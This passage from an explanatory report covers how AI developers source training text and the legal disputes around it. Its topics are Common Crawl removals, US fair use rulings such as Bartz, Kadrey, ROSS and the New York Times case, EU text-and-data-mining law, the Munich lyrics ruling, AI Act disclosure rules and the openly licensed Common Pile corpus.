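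C4 dates from 2019, so these restrictions came too late to keep the pages out of it. The audit shows what a developer would lose by respecting the owners' later wishes.

By January 2026, 79% of top news sites blocked at least one AI training crawler, according to figures from the marketing company BuzzStream cited by Search Engine Journal. That figure can't be compared directly with the 2024 audit, because it counts sites instead of text, covers only news, and treats a site that blocks one crawler like a site that blocks them all. Common Crawl still collected more than 2 billion pages from across the web in August 2026. Refusals probably reduce the supply of edited, up-to-date writing more than they reduce the total amount of text available to developers.

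### The dispute over Common Crawl

A publisher that blocks Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, keeps its new pages out of the archive, but older pages stay there unless Common Crawl removes them. In November 2025, Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that Common Crawl had misled publishers about these removals. Articles it had agreed to remove were still available, including some from the New York Times and from Danish publishers. The search tool on its website showed no results for some sites whose pages were still in the archive. Reisner also found paywalled articles there, although Common Crawl said it didn't go behind paywalls.

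Rich Skrenta, the foundation's director, denied lying to publishers. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, quotes him as saying that Common Crawl starts removal promptly but never claimed the work was "instantaneous or complete", and that the dataset's design affects how removal is done. The two sides may partly be describing the same thing when they disagree about paywalls. Some sites send every visitor the whole article and rely on a script in the browser to hide it from non-subscribers, so a crawler that doesn't run the script receives the full text without breaking into anything.

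In June 2026, Digital Content Next, a trade body for large American publishers, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter demanding that the foundation stop collecting and sharing members' protected content and delete what it already had. The trade body's lawyers argued that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime", so publishers shouldn't have to ask to be left out. They also objected that Common Crawl gives its archive to AI companies knowing how those companies will use it, and said they were considering whether Common Crawl's statements about removals amounted to misrepresentation. OpenAI and Anthropic have both donated money to the foundation.

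Skrenta declined to comment on the letter. He told a Common Crawl forum that the foundation was helping to develop standards for site owners to express their preferences. The foundation already publishes a registry of those who have opted out, including an entry from the News/Media Alliance that covers more than 900 news websites. Developers can use the registry to find out who objects, but nothing requires them to consult it. Even deleting a page completely from the archive wouldn't remove it from C4, FineWeb or any other corpus already built and downloaded.

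Developers' descriptions of their own data aren't always reliable. Microsoft had said that it trained its MAI models only on "enterprise grade, clean and commercially licensed data". But its June 2026 technical paper describes a mixture of licensed and publicly available text and lists Common Crawl among the sources, as The Decoder reports in *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data*. Microsoft says its own crawler respects robots.txt, but that doesn't cover pages collected by Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot. A site that had refused Microsoft's crawler but overlooked CCBot could still be in the corpus.

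### Fair use in the United States

American law allows copying without permission if the use is fair. Judges weigh four factors: why someone copied the work, what kind of work it is, how much they copied, and whether the copying harms its market. According to Mondaq's *Out Of The Shadow Library* (2026), judges often focus on market harm and on whether the purpose is "transformative", which roughly means new. AI developers generally admit copying works into their corpora but argue that this was fair. Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI. Three decisions have shaped the argument so far.

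| Case | What the developer trained | Was training fair use? | Do lost licence fees count as harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic (2025) | A chatbot's language model, on books | Yes | No |
| Kadrey v. Meta (2025) | Language models, on books | Yes, on the evidence presented | No |
| Thomson Reuters v. ROSS (2026) | A legal search tool, on summaries of rulings | No | Yes |

In Bartz, Judge William Alsup considered training separately from how Anthropic had acquired the books. He compared training to a person reading books, remembering their themes and style, and later writing something new. He accepted that Anthropic could buy printed books and scan them. But it had also downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries and kept them in a permanent collection, including books it no longer planned to train on. Alsup held that this collection served a different purpose from training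 and replaced copies Anthropic could have bought. He left open whether pirating a book solely to train on it could be fair use, according to Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026).

Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The money goes to the owners of about 482,000 works, or roughly $3,000 per work before fees. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) points out that the settlement doesn't cover future conduct, the models' output, or books missing from the list of covered works. It compensates owners for past piracy and doesn't establish whether other developers need a licence to train.

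Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta two days after Alsup's decision but was much less comfortable with the result, because he worried about market dilution. A model trained on gardening books, for example, could write thousands of new ones in a day, and these could together take most of the originals' sales even if they copied no sentences. Chhabria thought this could defeat a fair use defence, but the thirteen authors who sued Meta hadn't presented meaningful evidence of it. According to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), he wrote that copying books for training will often be illegal and that companies will generally have to pay. The case continues over a claim that Meta also uploaded books while downloading them through BitTorrent.

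Both judges refused to count the fees that authors might have earned by licensing their books for training. Chhabria considered the argument for counting them circular. Anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a possible fee, but a court first has to decide whether the owner was entitled to charge one. If the missing fee were enough to prove harm, every unlicensed use would be harmful.

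The Third Circuit did count those fees in September 2026, in what appears to be the first federal appeals court decision on training and fair use. ROSS Intelligence wanted to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, and trained its search tool on questions and answers built from Westlaw's headnotes (editors' summaries of points of law). ROSS could have used the court opinions themselves, which are free, but the headnotes were more convenient. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the judges wrote, as quoted in National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*.

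The judges found that ROSS had harmed both Westlaw's business and a growing market for headnotes as training data, even though Thomson Reuters hadn't sold any such licences to others. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) suggests that this can be reconciled with the California rulings if licence fees matter only when the use isn't transformative. The Third Circuit had already called ROSS's use "minimally transformative, at best" and didn't discuss circularity.

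The decision helps publishers less than its result suggests, because ROSS's tool could only return passages from existing opinions, and the court expressly distinguished it from generative AI. The Third Circuit declined to reconsider the case on 2 December, as Moreno (2026) reports in *3rd Circ. Won't Rehear Ross' Westlaw AI Copyright Appeal*.

### The New York Times case

The New York Times's 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft is the case most likely to test the argument on web text. Other news publishers have joined, and together they assert rights in 10.8 million works. Both sides have asked Judge Stein to decide fair use without a trial. At Bartz's rate of $3,000 a work, the publishers' claims would come to about $32 billion, although a news article is much shorter than a book and piracy isn't the main issue here.

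OpenAI and its supporters argue that training learns patterns and facts from articles, that copyright doesn't protect those patterns and facts, and that nobody reads the copies. The Justice Department backed OpenAI in September, telling the court that the public benefits "far outweigh any competitive harm", according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Backs OpenAI In New York Times' Copyright Case* (2026). The US Copyright Office had been more cautious in 2025, concluding that some training is fair use and some isn't, and that copying pirated works to make competing content is unlikely to be fair use. Twelve Democratic members of Congress complained in November that the Justice Department hadn't consulted the Copyright Office, as Boursorama reports in *Des députés démocrates examinent le dossier déposé par le ministère*.

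OpenAI also says its expert found only 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). If that rate of about one in 830,000 is right, verbatim copying is rare in ordinary use, but a billion chats would still contain about 1,200 such outputs. The count doesn't include close paraphrases or show how much a determined user could extract, which for some famous books is nearly the whole text.

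The publishers reply that they already sell licences for this use and that OpenAI's products compete with their reporting. Digiday quotes an internal message in which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called the products "largely substitutive, period". Microsoft's own figures showed that links to the Times and the Daily News drew 83% to 93% fewer clicks in its Copilot chatbot than in ordinary Bing search. This is strong evidence that chatbots replace visits to news sites, but weaker evidence about pretraining, because Copilot can look up an article and summarize it even if the article was not in the corpus.

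The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, made the same distinction in a brief that supports neither side. It argued that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Stein could therefore rule for OpenAI on training and still leave it owing publishers money. No decision had been reported by late November.

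A narrower claim also survived when the Second Circuit revived a suit against OpenAI by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet on 4 December 2026. The sites object that OpenAI removed copyright management information, such as an author's name or a copyright notice, when it took their articles for training, as Weld (2026) reports in *2nd Circ. Reopens Publishers' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*. If claims like this succeed, a routine step in cleaning web pages could be expensive, because tools that remove menus and footers often remove this information too.

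### The European exception

European Union law has a specific rule instead of a four-factor test. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis), unless the owner has reserved that right. A refusal that an American judge called a mere request can therefore have legal force in the EU if the owner expresses it properly.

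The EU's highest court is considering this exception in its first case on generative AI, brought by the Hungarian publisher Like Company against Google. Maciej Szpunar, the court's adviser, gave a non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026. He advised the court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. But he thought the exception would generally allow training that met its conditions, according to Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026).

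The Advocate General was stricter about chatbots' answers than about training. A chatbot may report the facts in an article, but it could infringe the publisher's rights if it bypasses a paywall or reuses the article's wording so recognizably that the user no longer needs the original, as the Society for Computers & Law explains in *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*. Google welcomed what he said about training. The European Publishers Council, in *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism’s Expense* (2026), welcomed his support for refusals written in ordinary language, which would give legal weight to the terms of service that crawlers now ignore. The Council also objected that publishers can't enforce an opt-out without evidence of what a developer used, and the publisher in this case had no such evidence.

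A court in Munich had meanwhile found a limit to the exception. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. OpenAI agreed that it had trained on them but argued that its models hold statistical patterns instead of texts, and that users cause any copying with their prompts. In November 2025 the court ruled for GEMA. Simple prompts, such as a request for a song's lyrics, produced long, nearly exact passages, so the judges concluded that the parameters contained copies, even if these took the form of probabilities and nobody could locate them. Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* reports the judges' reasoning that the exception permits copying for analysis but doesn't cover a lasting copy inside the model.

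Szpunar's opinion and the Munich ruling are compatible if the law allows training but not memorization. That would be awkward for developers, who can reduce memorization but can't reliably predict which texts a model will memorize. OpenAI has appealed the Munich ruling, arguing that the judges misunderstood how models work (Deutschlandfunk, *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten*, 2026).

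The same court went further in a 2026 case about Suno, a music generator. It applied American fair use law to copying that took place in the United States and ruled against the company, partly because Suno had got around YouTube's download restrictions. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) says the judges compared the model to an MP3 file, which also loses some detail but still holds the song.

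### What developers must disclose

The EU's AI Act partly addresses the evidence problem. Since August 2025, a company that releases a new general-purpose model in the EU has had to publish a summary of its training content and adopt a policy for respecting opt-outs. Companies have until August 2027 to do this for models that were already on the market. In the European Commission's template for the summary, a company lists its main datasets and, for text it crawled itself, the top 10% of domains by volume. Small companies can list fewer domains.

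A newspaper may find its domain on such a list, but the list won't show which articles the developer used. If the articles came through Common Crawl, the summary may list only Common Crawl. A pirated copy of a book would count towards the pirate site's domain, which may not be on the list. The summaries should make a mistake like Microsoft's easier to notice, but most authors will still need a court to order the developer to reveal more.

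### Is openly licensed text enough?

Developers often argue that good models need copyrighted text and that getting permission for all of it is impractical. Nikhil Kandpal, Brian Lester and colleagues tested the first claim in *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025). They collected 8 terabytes of openly licensed or public-domain text from 30 sources, including old books, government documents, research papers and program code. They then used it to train two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion.

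The Comma models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which had similar amounts of training on mostly unlicensed text. Comma did particularly well on tests of academic knowledge and programming. It did worse on some commonsense tests about everyday situations, which is consistent with Comma's training corpus having many papers and official documents but little casual writing.

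So unlicensed text isn't necessary for a useful small model. But Comma was compared with models from 2023, and Qwen3-8B, trained on many times as much text, scored far higher. Eight terabytes is about 2 trillion tokens before filtering, roughly a seventh of the distinct text in Beam's corpus. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, four passes over 2 trillion tokens would be worth about 7.4 trillion distinct tokens, which is enough for a model with 370 billion parameters by the Chinchilla rule. The Comma experiments don't show how good such a model would be, or how much the near absence of recent journalism and fiction would harm its performance.

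Open licences don't settle every question of permission. People sometimes attach them to work they don't own, which is hard to detect across millions of pages. Many licences also require anyone who reuses the text to credit the author, but a model's answer doesn't show which training documents contributed to it.
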